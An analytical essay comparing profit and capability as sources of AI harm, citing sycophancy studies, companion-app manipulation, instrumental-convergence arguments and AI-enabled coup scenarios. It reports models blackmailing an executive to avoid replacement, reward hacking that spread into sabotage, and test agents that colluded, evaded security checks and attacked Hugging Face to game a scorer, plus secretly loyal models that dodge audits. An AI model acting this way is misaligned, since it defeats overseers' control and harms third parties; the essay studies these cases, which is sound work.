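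An advertiser's interest can shape a model's answers without any change to the model's training. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve language models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in all of them. This suggests that the models were following a sponsor's instruction rather than pursuing sales as an aim of their own, since a habit acquired in training would probably be harder to switch off. Users would still have to suspect a problem before making the request. The paper also doesn't consider educating users a solution when the sponsored product is harmful.

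A company could go further and train the model on advertising revenue. Some of the research on placing advertisements already has an objective that could be used for this. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes a way to fit advertisements into a chatbot's answers and aims to maximise "social welfare", defined as the sum of the advertisers' and the platform's utilities. The proposal tries to keep advertisements relevant to the conversation, but the sum leaves out the user's benefit. The objective is openly commercial, and it is set before a model has learned anything.

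Banning advertisements wouldn't necessarily leave users better off. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, a cap on advertising makes the service less annoying but also reduces the return on improving it, because advertising helps pay for quality. A public service could escape that trade-off if its budget were secure, but it might be worse if its budget were small.

The best evidence in this area for the profit explanation comes from companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or lover. These apps usually treat engagement as a proxy for revenue. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of five major platforms, which found that all five used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave and that these tactics significantly increased engagement. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) cites research finding that some companions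 act disappointed when users leave. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that three of the apps it evaluated had relationship levels. In one of them, Paradot, users earn "relationship points". Erotic content was also common, even when users hadn't asked for it.

Designers add a points system deliberately, most likely to keep people in the app. The tearful goodbye is harder to explain, because auditors can't tell from conversations whether a designer wrote it into the instructions or the model learned it from what kept people talking. Either way, the company has little reason to remove it. A health service that offered a companion to lonely patients would have less reason to want it, unless it judged the programme by minutes of use, as public bodies have sometimes done with other services.

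### Sycophancy without shareholders

Models can flatter users even when their developers have no profit motive. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, and SmolLM3 comes from Hugging Face, a company. In one test, users described their beliefs and asked which side of an argument the model supported. A neutral model would agree with the user about half the time. The two non-profit models each agreed 93.5 per cent of the time, and the company's model agreed 91.7 per cent of the time.

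Apertus, the Swiss public model, also gives in to its users. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models a short moral story and wrote each model's first verdict for it. They then measured how much more often the model abandoned that verdict after the user stated the opposite opinion than after a neutral remark. For the smaller version of Apertus, the difference was 10 percentage points after pre-training, 27 after supervised fine-tuning and 30 in the released model.

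The fairest comparison holds the pre-trained model fixed and changes who finishes the training. Meta released the pre-trained Llama 3.1 model, from which both Meta and the non-profit Allen Institute made assistants. Huang and Cai tested both assistants with true and false factual claims. At the smaller size, Meta's assistant abandoned its verdict 22 percentage points more often when the user gave a contrary opinion, and the institute's Tülu 3 did so 12 points more often. At the larger size, the increases were 9 points for Meta's assistant and 13 for Tülu 3. A second way of presenting the conversation gave the same pattern. The non-profit therefore did better at the smaller size and worse at the larger one, which is not what one would expect if the owner's profit motive were the main influence.

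Averages can conceal large differences, however. In one of the moral stories, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user gave an opposing opinion, the chance that Hermes-3, another assistant built on Llama 3.1, would drop its verdict rose from 12 to 94 per cent, while for Meta's assistant it rose only from 49 to 60. Across the models they compared, Huang and Cai found that the later stages of training largely determine which questions a model gives way on. An owner's choices at those stages could affect this, even if the average doesn't show it.

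Preference training can make a model sycophantic even when no revenue is at stake, because people like being agreed with. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how such a bias enters the learned reward and then grows in the model's behaviour.

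A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much it can grow. Suppose that two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and that raters choose the agreeable one 55 per cent of the time. The standard statistical model of such choices sets the difference in reward equal to the logarithm of the odds, so agreement earns a bonus of δ = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum,

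odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before training × exp(δ/β).

With β = 0.1, the odds of agreement rise more than sevenfold, so a model that agreed half the time now agrees 88 per cent of the time. Optimising harder, with a smaller β, makes this worse. The formula has no term for revenue, so a university that bought the same ratings would get the same result.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) concludes that no amount of preference data can fix sycophancy, because the problem is the kind of signal, not its quantity. That seems right for preference data alone, but developers can combine it with rewards for accuracy. OpenAI believed its main reward signal had restrained GPT-4o's sycophancy in this way until the April update.

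Preference training is only one source of sycophancy, and perhaps not the largest. In the three models that Yang and colleagues studied, sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92 per cent of its level after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The preferred answers in the preference data leaned more towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, but supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples. Yang and colleagues hold developers' choice of data more responsible than users' tastes. This partly supports Sanders and Schneier's charge, on Schneier on Security, that developers choose to train models that flatter. But the Allen Institute, which had no shareholders, made such choices too.

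Researchers disagree about which stage of training does the damage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in the smaller OLMo 3 more than doubled after preference training. Yang and colleagues found an increase of only a few points for the same model. The two teams used different tests, and even the three tests Yang's team used often moved in different directions. The dispute matters for preventing sycophancy, but it hardly affects the comparison between owners, since non-profits use both stages.

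A more serious difficulty is that the non-profit models aren't entirely free of commercial influence. Much of their fine-tuning data consists of answers written by leading companies' models, which had already been through preference training. Some of the flattery in OLMo 3 may therefore come from companies. This can't explain all of it, because Huang and Cai found that most of the models they followed already gave way to users before fine-tuning, though pre-training text may also contain chatbot answers. A cleaner test would need a model whose builders used only human-written examples.

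### How far the evidence reaches

The profit motive has the most influence when a company chooses what to measure. It explains why companion apps reward people for staying and why an advertising system might leave the user out of its objective. A public owner could choose better measures, which would probably prevent some harm. But optimising for approval or votes can do much the same damage whoever owns the system. Public ownership would therefore help much more with companion apps than with sycophancy, where the non-profits have done no better so far.

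Profit may also influence how long a bad objective remains in a model. OpenAI withdrew its update because people noticed and objected. A model that misled only 2 per cent of its users and pleased the rest would cause fewer complaints and might make more money. An owner without a revenue target would be freer to look for such cases, but Williams and Carroll's experiment suggests that it would have to look deliberately, because the usual tests would not reveal them.

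These harms can be severe. Yang and colleagues mention cases that people have linked to sycophancy, including a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, which both led to lawsuits against OpenAI. A small bias in the answers can also affect a whole society when hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models. But none of these studies shows a model that resists correction or seeks power, and OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o in about a day. Most of the experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026, in conversations of one or two turns.

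The booking assistant comes closest to the catastrophic case. It lied because its reward depended on what the user believed had happened, and the user couldn't see what it had done. A supervisor may also be unable to see what a much more capable agent has done if the agent works for days and then reports its own success. A government laboratory that rewarded agents for satisfactory reports would give them the same incentive to lie.

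## How a capable system could be dangerous under any owner

An agent that lies about its work can do only limited damage while people can still correct it or switch it off. The capability explanation predicts that this safeguard will weaken as systems improve, because a capable agent may have reasons to resist correction whatever its task and whoever assigned it. Most of the argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by Nick Bostrom, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

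### From goals to power

The argument starts from the premise that intelligence doesn't determine goals, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence means skill at finding the means to an end, almost any level of it could in principle go with almost any final goal, including a pointless one such as making paperclips. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly good and want it. Even if it did discover what is good, it isn't clear why it would want it, since plenty of clever people knowingly do wrong. But the thesis only partly answers Chiang's objection that a superintelligence could as easily be a benevolent genie. It implies that intelligence alone won't make a system benevolent, but a developer might still build benevolence in.

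The argument also needs the premise that training doesn't reliably install the goal the developer intended. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) summarises two ways training can fail to do this. Developers may specify the wrong goal, as OpenAI did when it rewarded thumbs-up clicks, or they may specify the right goal but the system learns a different one that earns the same score. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. "Write correct code" and "make the tests pass" earn the same reward as long as the agent can't tamper with the tests. The developer can't tell which goal the agent has learned until tampering becomes possible.

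*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test in which Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, told OpenAI's o3 model to win at chess against a program it couldn't beat. The model never won fairly, but it tampered with the game in 88 per cent of runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to do so in 36 per cent. Both models were working properly and pursued the goal they were given, but their instructions didn't tell them not to cheat, which any human player would have understood.

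The last premise is instrumental convergence. Omohundro argued that agents with all sorts of goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from being changed. Thompson gives the example of an AI that cleans a factory, which will clean better if it can gather supplies and won't clean at all if someone turns it off. Such an agent only has to work out what its task depends on, and doesn't need a survival instinct or a fear of death.

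An AI system's reason to seek resources can be very weak. A model translating a letter has almost no use for money or another hour of operation, and trying to get them would be a poor way to finish the translation. The reason is stronger when a task is long and open-ended. It also grows with capability, because trying to grab resources makes sense only for an agent with a fair chance of succeeding.

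Carlsmith combined the premises into a forecast for the period up to 2070, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table, which is not Carlsmith's, gives an assessment of where an owner's motives could matter.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Could the owner's motives change it? |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build highly capable agents that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | A little, through investment |
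| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Yes |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | A little, since a cautious owner is harder to attract |
| Some deployed systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% | Yes, through testing and restraint |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Partly, through the speed of the response |
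| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Instrumental convergence doesn't involve an owner, but a forecast of catastrophe has to include one, because somebody has to build the system and decide to use it. If public ownership cut the probability of strong incentives from 80 to 40 per cent, it would halve the overall probability. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because Carlsmith's incentives include military power and scientific prestige as well as money.

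### Four outcomes and an off switch

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues formalized instrumental convergence mathematically. They proved that in a broad class of decision problems, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open.

An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to outcome A, or continue operating, which lets it choose between B, C and D. Draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of occurring. By symmetry, each outcome is the best with probability 1/4. Therefore

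P(the best outcome lies behind continued operation) = 3/4.

An agent that always chooses the most valuable outcome will avoid shutdown three times out of four, even though none of the draws gave survival any value of its own. The shape of the distribution does not affect this result, because any four different numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the largest number lands on B, C or D, the outcomes that avoid shutdown.

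If continued operation can lead to n outcomes, the probability that it is best is n/(n + 1), or 99 per cent when n = 99. A more capable agent usually has a higher n because it can bring about more outcomes. The formula doesn't include the owner, so the probability is the same for a charity's agent and a bank's agent with the same options.

The weakness of the example is that trained models aren't random draws of goals. A developer chooses the training data and the rewards, and can try to make a model accept shutdown. Suppose the values lie evenly between 0 and 1, and that training adds a bonus b to the value of shutdown. The probability that continuing is still best is then

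1 − b − (1 − bⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

Suppose a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep operating, which leads to several, and each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With three outcomes behind continued operation, the chance that the system does better by continuing is 75 per cent. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for shutting down lowers that chance to about 27 per cent. With 99 outcomes, the same bonus lowers it only from 99 per cent to 49. A bonus of 1 would reduce it to zero in both cases.

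On these assumptions, training can solve the problem, but training that was good enough for a weak system may not be enough for one with more options. The example doesn't show how large a bonus real training provides, or whether an agent that continues operating would do anything worse than finish its work. Answering both questions requires evidence from actual models.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

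*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Some were open-weight, such as DeepSeek-R1. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email for an invented company and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails it read showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal.

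Many models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Publishing a model's weights evidently made little difference to its behaviour here. The developers were companies, so the comparison can't show how a model from a public laboratory would have behaved. But the models' assigned goal was patriotic, not to earn anyone a profit, and a government could easily have written it.

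The researchers also tested the two pressures on the model separately. In some versions, the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal but nobody threatened to replace it. In others, the model faced replacement but had no conflict of goals. Either pressure alone led some models to misbehave, and with neither the misconduct almost disappeared. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since an agent has a reason to interfere with people only when they obstruct its goal.

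Some models misbehaved even when they were told that their successor would share their goal. An agent that cared only about the goal would have had little reason to object, because the successor would pursue it. Perhaps these models didn't believe the assurance. They may also have picked up the behaviour from their training text, which contains many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. In that case the danger doesn't depend on careful reasoning about means and ends, and it is harder to predict from theory. It still doesn't depend on the owner, because public and private developers train on much the same stories.

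### Cheating that spread

Anthropic's other 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined how a bad disposition can arise in training. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on some of Anthropic's real programming exercises that they knew it could cheat on, but did not train it to do anything worse than cheat.

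The model learned to cheat on programming exercises, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in unrelated tests. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

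The most effective remedy was to add a sentence to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Apparently the damage came less from the cheating than from what the model learned about itself by cheating against its instructions. Any developer, commercial or not, could add such a sentence, or could overlook flaws in its training exercises and produce the same disposition by accident.

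The cheating in the study was partly artificial because the researchers supplied the documents about it. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report in Fortune, describes a similar Anthropic test. After being repeatedly rewarded for shortcuts, a model was more likely to break rules in new simulations. In a cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. By then, OpenAI's agents had done much the same thing outside a simulation.

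### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards. Two staff members of METR, which measures how long AI systems can work on their own, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes most of this activity to an internal research model.

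The trouble began with tasks that no agent could complete as instructed. OpenAI's technical report says that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the models concluded that some tasks were impossible, and that this appears to have motivated them to cheat.

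Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his own summary of the inquiry, that within about four hours the agents found a general way to produce the right answers. They kept going because they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. Most of them attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so they could have handed in their answers on the first evening and received full marks.

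METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Their motives included getting information about the scorer or access to it (97 agents), finding solutions or records of earlier attempts (89), obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure (66), and helping other agents (21). AI systems sorted the motives, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general picture.

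That picture is the closest thing so far to instrumental convergence outside a laboratory scenario. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they were not hostile to it. They went after credentials and machines because these might help with a task unrelated to the company. A reader commenting on an investigator's post for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk, attributed the behavior to the system trying very hard to finish the task, which makes communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator useful.

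Some agents agreed to end their own runs or risk crashing them, because the result would give the others information about the scorer. Many of these volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer, so they had little to lose. This fits Omohundro's theory, in which an agent values survival only as a means to its goal. But the theory doesn't explain why they cared about the scores of agents with different tasks. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training had taught them to collaborate, but METR did not investigate this.

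The agents also knew that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited what they did for ethical reasons, and one refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Besides trying to fool the scorer, they often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. The strongest examples involved the organisations they were attacking, such as when one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description.

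OpenAI traced the conduct to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a reward for doing so. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident, as did attempts to probe parts of the system that the task didn't involve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, by Scott Alexander, argues that training a model for agency gives it the goals of succeeding at tasks and gaining capabilities that make success more likely. The incident gave Alexander a good part of the positive argument that AI would behave dangerously, which his 2018 reply to Chiang had lacked.

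Zuboff's image of technology as a puppet doesn't fit these events. The attack didn't increase OpenAI's revenue, and it embarrassed the company badly. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes OpenAI's own reference to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Commercial motives may explain why the agents existed and how OpenAI trained them, but they don't explain why an agent given an impossible exercise attacked Hugging Face.

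The incident also fell well short of a loss of control. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that the agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. Someone else paid for every machine they used, and OpenAI began shutting the runs down on 19 July. OpenAI is the only source for the account of how training produced the behaviour, because METR's investigation didn't cover that question.

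### Commercial haste

People who favour the profit explanation can reply that a less hurried developer would have prevented all this. Financiarul describes an industry in which safety checks compete with launch dates. In *What Happened*, Zvi complains that OpenAI gave its models impossible training tasks, failed to check the tasks and didn't reward the models for pointing out the error. Financiarul also reports that Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that agents in the July test got the same failing mark whether they admitted defeat or OpenAI caught them cheating.

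That was a serious mistake. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that admits a task is impossible gets 0. An agent that cheats and has a probability q of getting away with it has an expected reward of q, so cheating is better than honesty whenever q is above 0. Rewarding agents for reporting a broken task would have been an obvious improvement. Several people at OpenAI could presumably have noticed the problem with more time, so haste very probably made the incident more likely.

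Patience probably wouldn't have removed the danger. No task in ExploitGym was meant to be impossible, and METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw allows a break-in. OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every exercise can be solved as intended. A public laboratory training on the same scale would face the same difficulty. It would also want agents that persist with difficult work, because hospitals and tax offices have little use for agents that give up easily. But OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on a task, the more often they turned to forbidden methods.

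OpenAI wasn't the only company with this problem. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in which the setup instructions referred to software that didn't exist. The agent published harmful software under that name, and 15 real systems ran it. Both incidents began when an agent kept going with a task that couldn't be done as written. Anthropic is also a company, so this incident doesn't separate profit from capability, but it is evidence against blaming the habits of one unusually reckless firm.

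Better evidence comes from differences between companies under roughly the same commercial pressure. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for risks, measured reward hacking across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly. If the profit motive largely determined the rate, models from companies that all seek a profit shouldn't differ almost eightyfold.

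A developer's response to reward hacking evidently matters a great deal. OpenAI came first in these tests a few months after the worst known incident, so a company with a commercial reason to fix the problem seems to have made progress. A low score may overstate that progress, because developers can train a model on situations that resemble the tests. Still, the results suggest that buyers who want less reward hacking would do better to ask how a developer trains its models than who owns the developer.

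### Staged tests

Another objection is that researchers provoke the behaviour they report. The blackmail scenario gave the model a looming deadline, an executive who was having an affair, and few other ways to save its goal. No real office is like this, and a model that recognises the scenario as fiction may simply continue the story. The 96 per cent figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how often an assistant would blackmail an employer in ordinary use. It shows that the model could choose blackmail, and that its training didn't prevent the choice in a situation designed to invite it.

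Suspicion of a test can also make a model behave better. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably an evaluation, it blackmailed the executive in 6.5 per cent of cases. When it wrote that the situation was real, it did so in 55.1 per cent. This isn't a proper experiment, because the researchers didn't control what the model believed, and a model about to behave well might have been more likely to mention a test. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models misbehave only because they know the scenario is fictional.

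Models also cheat in tests without dramatic scenarios. Fortune (2026) reports that METR tried to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself, but the model attempted to cheat so often that METR couldn't assess its abilities with any confidence.

The Hugging Face incident was part of a test, although the company it harmed was real. The best argument that ordinary use is safer comes from OpenAI, which later measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. A separate automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Tests with reduced safeguards can evidently greatly exaggerate the risk to customers.

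A hundredfold reduction may still leave a large risk when a company runs enormous numbers of agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that one run in 50 goes wrong without the surrounding software and one in 5,000 goes wrong with it. A million runs would then produce 200 incidents instead of 20,000. The reduction also depends on the owner keeping the safeguards in place. OpenAI reduced them in July for the legitimate purpose of measuring what its models could do. A defence ministry with the same purpose would probably reduce them too.

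### Whether a superintelligence would respond to incentives

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, accepts nearly all the premises but disputes the conclusion. He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and whose only goal is to acquire resources, such as the zinc that people own. He argues that it will still avoid waste, because waste would hinder any goal, and will therefore trade with people when trading takes fewer resources than stealing.

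In Thompson's first model, people can punish the AI, and they will if they would lose less from punishing it than from the theft. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc instead of stealing it. The July test had no such deterrent, because an agent that got caught would only fail, which it already expected to do. The model therefore predicts the cheating quite well. But it also assumes that people can see a theft when it happens. When OpenAI's agents faced possible disqualification, they tried to deceive the scorer, and a stronger agent might try to deceive a government.

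Thompson then removes the punishment. If several equally strong AIs compete, people can move their production to whichever takes least, so each has a reason to restrain itself. If a single AI rules alone, it depends on what people will produce later. It can plunder everything now for a gain of S, after which impoverished people yield only s in each later period. Or it can tax them moderately and collect T in every period. If δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period compared with the present one, it prefers taxation when

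δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the AI taxes if δ is at least about 0.74. Thompson expects a machine without a natural lifespan to be patient enough. In his bleakest version, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on, and a fairly patient AI pays them in advance to produce more. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it doesn't care about the future.

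Some researchers hope to make AI safer by training it to care only about the near future, which would give it less reason to accumulate power. Thompson warns that a short-sighted AI would be more likely to plunder. That is true of an AI that can already take whatever it likes. But a short horizon might prevent a weaker AI from ever reaching that position, so the proposal could still be sensible for the systems developers are building now.

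The model's weak point is Thompson's assumption that s, the yield after the plunder, is smaller than T because ruined people produce little. A superintelligence could replace those people with machines. If the machines yielded 40 a period from the same mines, the AI would hold back from plunder only if δ were at least 70/60. Since δ cannot exceed 1, the AI would plunder however patient it was.

Thompson anticipates part of this. He argues that even an AI that is better than people at everything would leave them the simpler work, because its time is worth more elsewhere. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that people would earn enough to live on or that the AI would leave them the land and energy they need. Horses, for example, could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but farmers found better uses for the fields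 that had fed them.

The argument doesn't give much support to the profit explanation either. Its payoffs go only to the AI or to humanity as a whole, and the AI's former owner doesn't appear. Thompson disagrees with Bostrom and Carlsmith about how badly people would fare under a machine they couldn't control, not about whether a different owner would help. The future he defends is also grim. A dominant AI would rule as a "rational autocrat", much as a human ruler with the same machines might, and he accepts that it could keep people as slaves as long as it left them enough to stay productive. Humanity would survive this, but Carlsmith would still count it as a permanent loss of power.

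## How capable AI could let any owner take power

A human ruler who commanded such machines would need them only to obey, not to have aims of their own. This is the second claim in the capability explanation. Agents that exceed their instructions as readily as OpenAI's did in July 2026 would be less useful to him.

### The power to refuse

Rulers have always depended on people who can refuse an order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused an outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency. The episode is one of the historical examples in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of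 advanced AI.

Refusal matters most in the army and the police. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways it restrains a government. Because soldiers come from the population, they may overthrow a government that harms the population too badly, or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

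Suppose, with invented figures, that an illegal order needs 20 officers to cooperate, and each independently obeys with probability 0.8. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If obedient machines replace 15 of the officers, the chance rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Forethought thinks coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers expect other soldiers to stay loyal. But the example shows why a leader could gain a great deal from partial automation. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, which kept the rest of the army from intervening.

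An AI system could also refuse to help its owner take power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. So a company with investors to satisfy has chosen to limit its own power. But according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the constitution does not govern the models that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense, where this kind of refusal would seem most relevant.

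Robots' refusal to obey is also easier to overcome than people's. Twenty officers would each judge an order separately, while 20,000 robots running the same model may in effect make a single judgment. If that model rejected illegal orders 99 per cent of the time, a ruler's first attempt would have a 1 per cent chance of success, about the same as with the 20 officers. He could then reword the order and try again, perhaps with another AI's help, and the robots wouldn't remember the first attempt unless someone had designed them to.

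Many commanders wouldn't want such a model anyway, because they couldn't fully control a weapon that sometimes overruled them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could permit the kind of human disobedience that has helped to prevent nuclear war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of American missiles and correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. But few governments would buy a missile system that could disregard attack warnings on its own.

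### Openly loyal systems

Forethought's report describes three routes by which a small group could take over a country. All three require AI far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared in April 2025. In the first, a leader fills an institution with AI systems that openly put his orders above everyone else's.

Capable AI could let someone take power even if nobody had planned a coup. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival is rising. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both him and the law, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Years later, a president who wants to stay in office could discover that the robots will help him do so, even if that means breaking the law.

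A head of state is best placed to take this route, because his demand for obedience sounds legitimate. A military commander could try it with the forces under him, but he would need the systems to rank his orders above the government's. A company chief normally has no army, but he can replace his staff with obedient systems.

Profit has little to do with the head of state's motives or the pressure to deploy the robots quickly, but it could matter more inside a company. In another of Forethought's scenarios, some engineers propose that an AI replacing senior staff should obey ethical constraints as well as the law, and managers reject the idea because it would reduce productivity. Most managers with quarterly targets would feel the same temptation. But a public laboratory racing a foreign one would have a similar reason to reject the constraints, and its managers could also appeal to patriotism.

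These scenarios are hypothetical. The best evidence for them is that leaders, including elected ones, try to extend their powers when they can. Forethought cites research on such cases and calls them "not uncommon".

### Secretly loyal systems

On the second route, systems seem to serve the public but secretly serve one person. A chief executive who had replaced most of his researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models loyal to him. Those models would make their successors loyal to him too, and eventually an army would buy systems descended from them. The army would inspect the systems, but the company might understand them much better than the inspectors did.

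Forethought considers leaders inside AI projects the greatest threat here, although government officials or foreign spies could also tamper with a model. A general who only buys the finished product has fewer opportunities. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests on the first models built to have such a loyalty. Auditors without access to a model's internals seldom detected it, but checks of the training data reliably did. This is evidence that a loyalty can be hard to detect from outside. The rest of the route, in which the loyalty passes through several generations of models and into an army, is still conjecture.

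The profit motive mostly works against making AI secretly loyal to a company's chief executive. A company caught selling weapons with such a loyalty would lose its customers and probably fail, so its shareholders have good reason to want thorough audits. The chief executive would be pursuing power against their interests. The profit motive could still make this easier for him, because a company that automates research to get ahead also removes the employees who might have noticed what he was doing. Forethought expects the desire for both wealth and power to drive that automation, with few obstacles for executives.

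### Exclusive access

The third route works even if no one else adopts AI. Someone with sole use of the strongest systems could have them break into an army's autonomous weapons, design new weapons in secret or find weaknesses in a constitution. This person would need a large lead over everyone else, because otherwise other people's systems could find and repair the same weaknesses.

Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A developer four months ahead of its rivals would then have a lead comparable to the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The third route depends heavily on this one researcher's forecast being roughly right, because at the ordinary pace of progress a four-month lead would rarely be enough to overpower a state.

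Company executives and senior officials are the most likely to have such access. A commander would have it only if his government gave him control of a project. Commercial forces could help create the lead, because the cost of training the best models keeps rising. According to research that Forethought cites, the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which almost no one could afford. Companies also run the first models of a new generation internally for months before customers can use them.

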